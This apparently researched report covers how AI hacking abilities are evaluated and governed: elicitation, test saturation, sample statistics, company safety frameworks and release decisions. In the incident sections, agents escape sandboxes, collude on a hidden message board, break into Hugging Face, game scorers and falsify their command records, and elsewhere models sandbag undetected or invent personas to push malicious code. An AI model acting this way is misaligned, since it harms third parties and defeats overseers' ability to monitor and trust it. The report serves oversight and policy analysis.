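A model's score depends on the software around it, which testers call a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model tools and instructions and sets how long it can work. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attributes Beam's hacking score to the harness as much as to the model, and warns that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. AISI likewise thinks that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results on Zero Energy. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, although a skilled criminal would have little reason to let a model work unaided for 15 hours.

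The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers get out of a model and what someone else could get. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, describes a recurring pattern in which one study reports poor performance and a later one reports much better performance from the model, through extra effort, experience or luck. Palisade proposes letting teams compete to get the best performance, and tried this at two capture-the-flag events. The method suits models that are already public, because a developer can't easily give dozens of competing teams an unreleased model with its safeguards off.

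Token limits are easier to study because testers can raise them and measure the effect. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its narrow tasks only with 10 million tokens or more, and some of these needed up to 50 million. Models would have failed all of these tasks at the institute's standard limit of 2.5 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand what recent models can do.

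*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that, on AISI's simulated networks, each tenfold increase in the computing power a model uses during the attack improves its performance by roughly the same amount, with no plateau so far. If a model completes 10 steps with 1 million tokens and 15 with 10 million, it should complete about 20 with 100 million. The score therefore depends partly on the token limit the tester sets. GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens on Zero Energy, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more tokens or different prompting.

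Refusals lower a model's scores when testers can't get a version that doesn't refuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused AISI's tasks, so the institute repeated those attempts. SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra's biology skills, left refused questions out of its scores. This assumes the model would have done as well on the questions it refused as on the ones it answered, which may be wrong if it refuses the hardest or most dangerous ones.

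A model might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when instructed to, could deliberately underperform in tests without the company's monitors noticing. Monitoring therefore can't be relied on to catch a model that hides its hacking ability, though this is not evidence that Astra did so on its own. In a later revision of Astra's system card, OpenAI cautioned that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliable behaviour elsewhere, partly because the model may recognise tests. OpenAI wants auditing methods that examine more than the model's written reasoning.

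### When every new model passes

Testers call a test saturated when models score so well that the test can measure little further improvement. OpenAI retired both CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag set for this reason before testing Astra. It had used both to judge whether a model reached High, the level below Critical.

According to Irregular, a saturated test can still confirm that a model has reached a certain level, reveal a loss of ability, compare smaller models and measure particular skills. It is much worse at finding the upper limit of the best models' abilities. If one model scores 98% and its successor 99%, the successor may be only slightly better, or it may be able to break into targets far harder than any in the test.

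A low score on CVE-Bench once gave developers some reason to think that a model fell short of the High threshold. Now that models score almost perfectly, a developer deciding on a release needs a harder test to judge whether the next model falls short of Critical.

Models with the same score can still differ in cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model's median cost was less than half the older model's. The lower cost makes the newer model more dangerous, because more people can afford to carry out attacks and attackers can repeat them against more targets.

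A test can't distinguish between models if all of them pass it or none do. When Irregular published *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, recent models had mostly saturated its existing tasks, even those it rated hard, while no model had solved its new attack scenarios. Astra has since completed nine of the ten scenarios in one of Irregular's current suites. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reported that the industry was already redesigning its tests by July 2026. Even so, models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it.

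Current software may stay useful for testing longer, because its maintainers keep fixing it. But nobody knows beforehand how hard it is to attack. A tester who plants a flaw knows roughly what finding it requires. With current software, Irregular has to estimate the difficulty from features such as past security reviews and the strength of the defences, then correct the estimate after seeing how models perform.

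### What ten attempts can show

Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. Ten attempts are too few to tell which model is better. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For three successes, its lower end is the rate *p* at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of such tests:

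1 − (1 − p)^10 − 10p(1 − p)^9 − 45p²(1 − p)^8 = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07

The upper end is the rate at which a model would succeed three times or fewer in only 2.5% of such tests, or about 0.65. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

| Test and model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
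| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |
| FrontierCyber, GPT-5.6 Sol | 34 of 226 | 11–20% |
| FrontierCyber, GPT-6 Astra | 86 of 226 | 32–45% |

The intervals for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 overlap almost completely. If both models had a true success rate of 25%, they would get different scores about 79% of the time. AISI later reported a score of 3 out of 10 for GPT-5.5, which removes the apparent difference between the models.

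The increase from 3 to 6 successes between two versions of Mythos Preview is also weak evidence that the newer version is better. If the versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 37% of the time. The newer version also finished "Cooling Tower", which gave AISI another reason to think it was better.

A tester needs about 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 20% success rate and a 30% one. AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of 100 million tokens with Opus 4.6. At that price, 290 runs would cost about $25,000, which a government institute or an AI company could afford for an important comparison.

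GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes are good evidence that it can reliably break into Zero Energy, a network that AISI designed, but more runs on that network can't show how a model would do on another. AISI treats comparisons based on its few ranges as weaker evidence than those based on its many narrow tasks. FrontierCyber's 226 challenges make the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol much more convincing.

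### Did "hardened" mean the same thing?

Astra defeated hardened targets in OpenAI's tests, but it did not defeat any fully hardened target in Irregular's. This apparent conflict matters because OpenAI defines Critical partly by what a model can do to hardened systems.

The word "fully" may explain much of the apparent contradiction. Irregular's browser was not fully hardened because its sandbox was off, so Astra's success there doesn't contradict the company's statement. In OpenAI's trial, Astra's final exploit worked on the official release. OpenAI's claim holds if "hardened" means a major browser as released to the public. For the operating system, OpenAI mentions only "a hardened configuration", which could mean many things.

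Irregular doesn't say how many challenges it considers fully hardened. If there were only a few, Astra's failure on them is weak evidence of its limits. Irregular's hardest group had seven challenges, and a model with an independent 20% chance of solving each would fail all seven about a fifth of the time. Irregular also set a fixed budget for each challenge, which may have been much smaller than the time and help OpenAI allowed.

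OpenAI's evidence is also limited, because the company chose the targets and describes two successes without saying how many attempts they took or whether Astra failed against anything else. The two findings are probably compatible. Astra can get past the defences of at least some major products if it has enough time and help from other agents, but nobody has shown that it can do so across most well-protected systems. One of OpenAI's two criteria for Critical requires zero-day exploits in "many" hardened systems, and success against two targets is weak evidence that Astra meets it.

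The other criterion is carrying out a new, complete attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results on Zero Energy later supported OpenAI's judgement on this point, according to Thesis9, though some of that network's Windows protections were off. Testers could clear up much of the confusion by listing which defences were active, even if they couldn't name the products.

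### Why failure proves less than success

A working exploit shows that a model can write one, while a failed attempt may only reflect poor tools, a small budget or bad luck. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI-assisted attacks, therefore treats a developer's measurement as a lower bound on ability. AISI likewise calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling". Testers also need to check successes, as Astra's use of the wrong V8 flaw shows, but they can at least examine the exploit.

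Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a certain system on each independent attempt. A tester who tries ten times has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of getting in at least once. To be 95% confident that the chance per attempt is below 1%, the tester would need about 300 failures in a row, and the conclusion would apply only to that system and to the tools and budget used in the test.

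Because it is so hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, a developer may ask whether it can rule the ability out instead of waiting until tests demonstrate it. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it wrote that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. Further tests then led it to conclude that Astra had reached that level. Under this standard, developers will sometimes restrict a model unnecessarily. They must also use judgement, since no finite number of failures rules out an ability completely. And they can benefit from poor testing, because a model tested with bad tools and a small budget will look safer than it is.

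*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* proposes that developers publish the testing conditions along with the score, so that others know what the testers did not try. It also calls the elicitation gap the best argument for restricting access, because a developer that can't tell what others will get out of a model has good reason to limit who can use it. It says developers of open-weight models should do their elicitation testing before release, since they will have no control afterwards.

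The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) rated the overall risk from the hacking ability of an open-weight coding model from Meta as moderate. The testers gave the model only basic tools, which they admit may have underestimated its ability, and left the effect of further training for malicious purposes to future reports. Anyone who downloads the model can give it better tools and do that training, so the tests may not capture the full risk.

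## How does a test result become a decision to delay, restrict or release?

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks because a high score on a hacking test does not by itself oblige a developer to do anything. The frameworks state in advance which abilities worry the company and what it will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer must apply stated safeguards. Companies can more easily agree to a burdensome precaution before anyone knows which product it will delay, and outsiders can compare a company's later conduct with its published rule.

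### From threshold to decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most detailed rules on hacking. It covers abilities that could lead to "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ordinary cybercrime falls far below that level.

The framework has two thresholds for hacking. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

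- Without human help, it can find flaws and write "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems".
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI must have strong enough safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it, because the model could do damage inside the company or someone could steal it. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High, and Astra reached Critical about seven months later.

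OpenAI starts with automated tests, and for each one it chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper study, such as trials led by experts. It also considers how sound the tests were. This discretion is useful for results like Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which memory may have inflated, but it also lets a company dismiss an inconvenient result.

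If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a further report on the ways severe harm could occur, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The framework defines severe harm in numbers but leaves these people to judge what counts as "sufficiently" minimizing the risk.

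### Three companies' rules on hacking

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for hacking. Its table of dangerous abilities covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Hacking skill matters only indirectly, for example if it would help a model sabotage the company that built it. The policy also separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow unilaterally.

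Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one hacking threshold, "Cyber uplift level 1". A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also sets an earlier alert level for advance warning. Before releasing a model that has reached the threshold, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable.

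Google DeepMind's rules also allow for staged release. The company considers the size of the audience when it assesses risk, so a small private release may be acceptable when a public one would not be. It can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if its internal reviewers accept the risk.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2, from 15 April 2025 | 3.4, from 8 July 2026 | 3.1, from 17 April 2026 |
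| Hacking thresholds | High and Critical | None | Cyber uplift level 1 |
| When misuse safeguards become mandatory | Before release for High, during development for Critical | No rule specific to hacking | Before release outside the company |
| Who decides | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "The appropriate governance function" |

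OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three. The company said in August 2026 that it would revise the text, but in September it still applied the 2025 definition of Critical to Astra.

These differences would matter for a model like Astra. Google DeepMind's rules would require the company to protect the weights of a model with hacking ability during development, but would not require safeguards against misuse until the company released the model to outsiders. Anthropic's policy would not require either measure because of hacking ability alone. Only OpenAI had a rule under which a hacking test could stop training.

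### Astra, from August to September

Astra's own hacking ability and a security incident in July both slowed it down. In the incident, other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. In response, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but let other work continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had told the government voluntarily.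 Axios thought OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing down one of its own models because of its hacking ability.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused, along with the company's largest planned run of reinforcement learning. This kind of training rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first. It also described new monitoring of its training and tests. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

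On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large training run after putting the new requirements in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so the pause did not directly determine when the first version could come out.

**1 September.** OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached Critical. In the same announcement, it said that its safeguards were good enough for release.

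On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra to the public, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, with access for members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, to come later.

Reaching Critical therefore led to tighter control of training, stronger safeguards and limits on who could use the hacking functions, but it did not prevent a general release. OpenAI designed the framework so that even the highest threshold calls for safeguards and does not ban release.

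It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rule on development. OpenAI had written that at the Critical level of hacking ability it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. In August it halted only part of Astra's development. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, or that the new security requirements were the standard it had needed to specify. It did not discuss the rule in its August announcements, and it did not set out what safeguards for a Critical model must cover until 1 September, the day it confirmed the level.

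### The evidence for Astra's safeguards

OpenAI had to show that its safeguards covered both the risk of someone using Astra for an attack and the risk of Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised.

On misuse, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. OpenAI says in the system card that it built its fixed set of jailbreaks to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do badly.

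A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be too low if it were the only protection. Suppose an attacker tries ten different jailbreaks, each with an independent 8.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

OpenAI therefore also relies on classifiers and account checks, and it tested Astra together with these safeguards. Previously reported jailbreaks did not lead to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. A search for new jailbreaks found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and OpenAI took measures against them. Four private companies also looked for jailbreaks. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, but they found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak.

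OpenAI tested whether models would take unauthorised actions by giving them very hard hacking tasks and placing decoy targets nearby, so that they could attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests. Astra never did. This is encouraging, but Astra may have recognised some of OpenAI's tests as tests.

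OpenAI found that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to reveal incriminating information in that reasoning, which makes Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it sees the model's own good behaviour as the main protection against unauthorised actions, and monitoring as an additional one.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on an internal report about the safeguards, and the company's leadership then decided that the safeguards were sufficient. The public summary left out details useful to attackers. Outsiders took part in the testing, but the framework gives them only an advisory role.

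### Anthropic's choice to withhold Mythos Preview

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April. Its *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills, and adds in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so for the first time Anthropic spent 24 hours checking a model's behaviour before staff could use it widely. Employees got an early version on 24 February. After further testing revealed its hacking skills, Anthropic decided to release it only to a small number of partners.

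Anthropic also assessed Mythos Preview under its policy and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new biological and chemical weapons would stay low even after a general release. The policy would not have prevented Anthropic from selling the model to everyone.

In a LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier*, one commenter objected to the interpretation that the policy had "failed to gate" the release. The commenter thought Anthropic might have seen a specific danger that the policy was not meant to cover. That may be right, but it is still a serious gap, because the policy had no threshold for the ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic has since amended the policy three times without adding one.

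The policy allows this kind of voluntary caution. Anthropic (2026) explains in its change log that version 3.1, which took effect five days before the Mythos Preview announcement, clarified that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate. But a voluntary restriction is hard for outsiders to check. They can compare OpenAI's treatment of Astra with rules from 2025, but Anthropic's policy contained no standard for when the restriction on Mythos Preview should end.

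### The six-week delay in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own employees' use of a new model while it strengthened its monitoring, because the model might take unauthorised actions such as hacking.

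Amodei said Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The public therefore knows the date, but Anthropic decides how much progress is enough. Outsiders may learn more this time, because Anthropic has given "employee-like access" to evaluators from SecureBio, the research group METR and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will also try waiting two weeks before it uses its most advanced models to train new ones.

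Anthropic restricted a model in April mainly because of what it could do, but delayed one in November because the safeguards were not ready. The November reasoning is closer to OpenAI's framework, which allows a more capable model to go on sale once its safeguards are strong enough.

### Can companies police themselves?

In all these cases, the company that would earn money from a release also wrote the rules, judged the evidence and made the decision. It can change the rules when they become inconvenient.

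In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of ability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the world may become less safe. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

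Anthropic's argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company doesn't stop its competitors. But it also means the commitment weakens as competition increases, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners. The policy still promises to delay in some cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, but only for models that pass the threshold for automated research. Hacking ability alone would not trigger these promises.

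Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July, and not every change weakened it. In April it allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group guaranteed to see the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's board must approve every change, and the company publishes each one, but nobody outside the company can block a change.

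OpenAI's rules did not keep up with its models. In 2025, it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out that level for Astra. OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguards for a Critical model while it was already developing a model that might be one.

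All three companies also let competitors' behaviour affect their decisions. If a similar model with weak safeguards is already public, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. At Anthropic, the board and the trust must both approve a decision that relies heavily on this kind of argument. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

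This makes some sense, because restricting one model achieves little if attackers can easily get an equally capable one. But if several companies reason this way, each careless release makes the next easier to justify. OpenAI's conditions are the strictest of the three, but a company that is more careful than a reckless competitor may still not be very careful.

The best reply to these criticisms is that both companies accepted costly delays and announced them. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Amodei also called Anthropic's delays costly. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have chosen a less expensive measure than stopping its largest training run. Announcing a delay also makes it harder to abandon quietly,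 because journalists and competitors can ask what has changed.

This is evidence of restraint, but only over short periods. The training pause lasted two weeks, Astra came out less than a month after the first warning, and Anthropic's latest delay is six weeks so far. Neither company has shown that it would wait a year while a competitor took its customers. OpenAI's two-week pause also followed a security incident that had already drawn scrutiny, so the company may have had little choice. Outsiders mostly hear about the delays that companies decide to announce, and would probably never know if executives considered a delay and rejected it.

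Anthropic waited longer than OpenAI, even though it had no written threshold for hacking. OpenAI had an explicit rule and released Astra 27 days after its first warning, while 63 days passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and the public release of Fable 5. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 was a later model with added safeguards, but it suggests that executives' judgement mattered at least as much as the rules. Anthropic's policy would have allowed a different chief executive to release Mythos Preview in April.

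Outside checks would help, but so far they are limited. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate. For now, it promises roughly yearly outside reviews of whether it followed its own procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. GovAI notes that company frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Where such a law makes a company's promise binding, the company can no longer drop it just by revising its policy.

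## What can go wrong while a model is still being tested?

To measure a model's hacking ability properly, testers turn off its safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time. This makes the model they test more dangerous than the version most customers will get. Staged release limits who can use a model, so it doesn't protect against what the model does on its own during a test.

Tests of AI models went wrong twice in July 2026. OpenAI's models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test on OpenAI's own research systems. Two weeks later, a model that AISI was testing tried to trick real people into running malicious code.

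### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a known flaw into a working exploit. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI ran them with reduced refusals and without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. It later asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the models had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task with tools. Most of the trouble came from a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents, and had never planned to release. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

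Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, here an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But the agents could install software from a service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could go online. They found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to reach the internet. They also used it as a message board. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August shows that this had begun in the spring, while the company was still training the models:

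- 12 May: an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file
- 26 May: agents get onto the internet through the service, and around this time an internal team notices both the messages and the internet access
- 27 June: a security alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that there is no need to stop it
- 4–6 July: the agents' activity knocks out the service, and responders discover that agents had taken administrator control of it and rebuild it
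- 7 July: hacking tests resume
- 8 July: agents get online again and set up a new message board
- 11–13 July: agents break into Hugging Face
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion
- 19–20 July: an alert leads OpenAI to its own agents
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its involvement

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. They went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site.

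Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, which was flagged by its detection system, a tool that uses language models to sort security signals. The company then used an open-weight model to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events, because commercial models had blocked its requests. It reported the attack to the police and other authorities without knowing whose agents were responsible or which model they ran on. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Three days later OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of the credentials.

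OpenAI (2026) wrote in its 21 July announcement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This is true of the alert on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion and told the public. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. OpenAI also had to clarify its description of the main model as a "pre-release model". A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype never intended for the public, and that it had since deactivated and encrypted the model and withdrawn it from researchers.

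No model that OpenAI planned to release took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. However, on 19 July a different research model, from the same family as Astra, regained administrator access to OpenAI's package service using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI stresses that this model's later training differed from Astra's.

### Isolation, oversight and alignment

OpenAI had cut the sandboxes off from the internet, but they could still reach a service that was connected to it. Many sandboxes shared that service and the same login details, so agents with unrelated tasks came across each other's notes. Responders closed the routes they knew about when they rebuilt the service in July, but agents found another within two days.

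The size of the test made an escape more likely. Suppose each of 20,000 agents has an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9999^20,000 ≈ 86%

A trial with 300 agents would reveal the problem only about 3% of the time. Because the agents could share what they found, many could use a single agent's success. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

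The failure of oversight is harder to excuse, because people inside OpenAI had seen warning signs. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, yet OpenAI writes that its existence was not apparent to the leaders who dealt with the outage a week later. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It now requires them for all training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

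The third failure was in the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matched what OpenAI intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of it to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a good score. Some agents had been rewarded for cheating in this way during training, which made similar behaviour more likely later. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

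OpenAI first said that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions. The outside investigators concluded that the agents had done it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they had also read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. Hiding the solutions better would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents could already produce the right answers.

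At least some of the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on their shared board. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part.

Some agents also falsified the record of their own work. In roughly 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had made it look as if it had run a different command from the one it ran. These cases were small trials and easy to spot. OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two accounts may be compatible, because Greenblatt saw no agent successfully edit the stored transcripts afterwards, and an unedited transcript can still contain false output. Testers who rely on transcripts to judge whether a model solved a task fairly need to check for such output.

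The outside inquiry was short and narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they would examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They write that they stand by their conclusions but were mindful of the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its response to the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes only from OpenAI.

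### AISI's test with the internet left on

AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions that models took without escaping. The institute ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It deliberately allowed internet access, as a human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

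In the most serious incident, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledges that only human vigilance prevented harm in several cases.

Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from one run, so the behaviour appeared in 1 of its 35 runs (3%), compared with 9 of Mythos 5's 43 (21%). These rates do not reliably indicate how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left online.

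AISI blames its own setup for part of what happened. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. It had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI discovered them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving a test machine. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

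AISI was not certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The institute's analysis had so far produced mixed evidence.

### What the developers and testers changed

Right after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most advanced models in research systems where they could run code or reach the internet. It checked each kind of work separately before allowing that work to restart. High-risk tests now run offline, without even an indirect route to the internet through another service. If a task needs web pages, the model can get them only through a tightly controlled service that stores copies. Two independent sets of network controls surround each sandbox, so one flaw should not be enough for a model to get out. OpenAI also removed the package service from these environments.

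OpenAI also now requires a model like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees may use it, and it encrypts its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Someone who steals an encrypted checkpoint can't run it without the key. OpenAI also intends to evaluate models it will never release. That policy would have covered the main model in the July incident. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Mythos Preview in February.

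However, an alignment evaluation can't protect the systems it runs on, because testers have to give a new model tools and see what it does before they know whether it can be trusted with them. The isolation therefore has to work from the first run. OpenAI's trouble began even earlier, during training.

OpenAI is also introducing new graders in training that reward a model for recognising a broken task and either asking for clarification or stopping. This addresses a cause of both incidents, since AISI's agents also faced tasks that seemed to have no permitted solution.

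A developer's own precautions do not cover models it lends to others. In August, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had broken into another organisation's system over the internet after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Outside testers need the same protections as the developer, because they often receive the model with its safeguards off. AISI staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. The institute is also adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block actions outside the test, and checks that every task can be solved by the intended route. Developers could make measures like these a condition of access.

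### Realism against isolation

Tighter isolation can make a model look less capable than it is. This may partly explain why Astra defeated hardened targets in OpenAI's trials, which allowed web access, but didn't defeat any fully hardened target in Irregular's offline tests. A developer with only offline results could easily underestimate a model and release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

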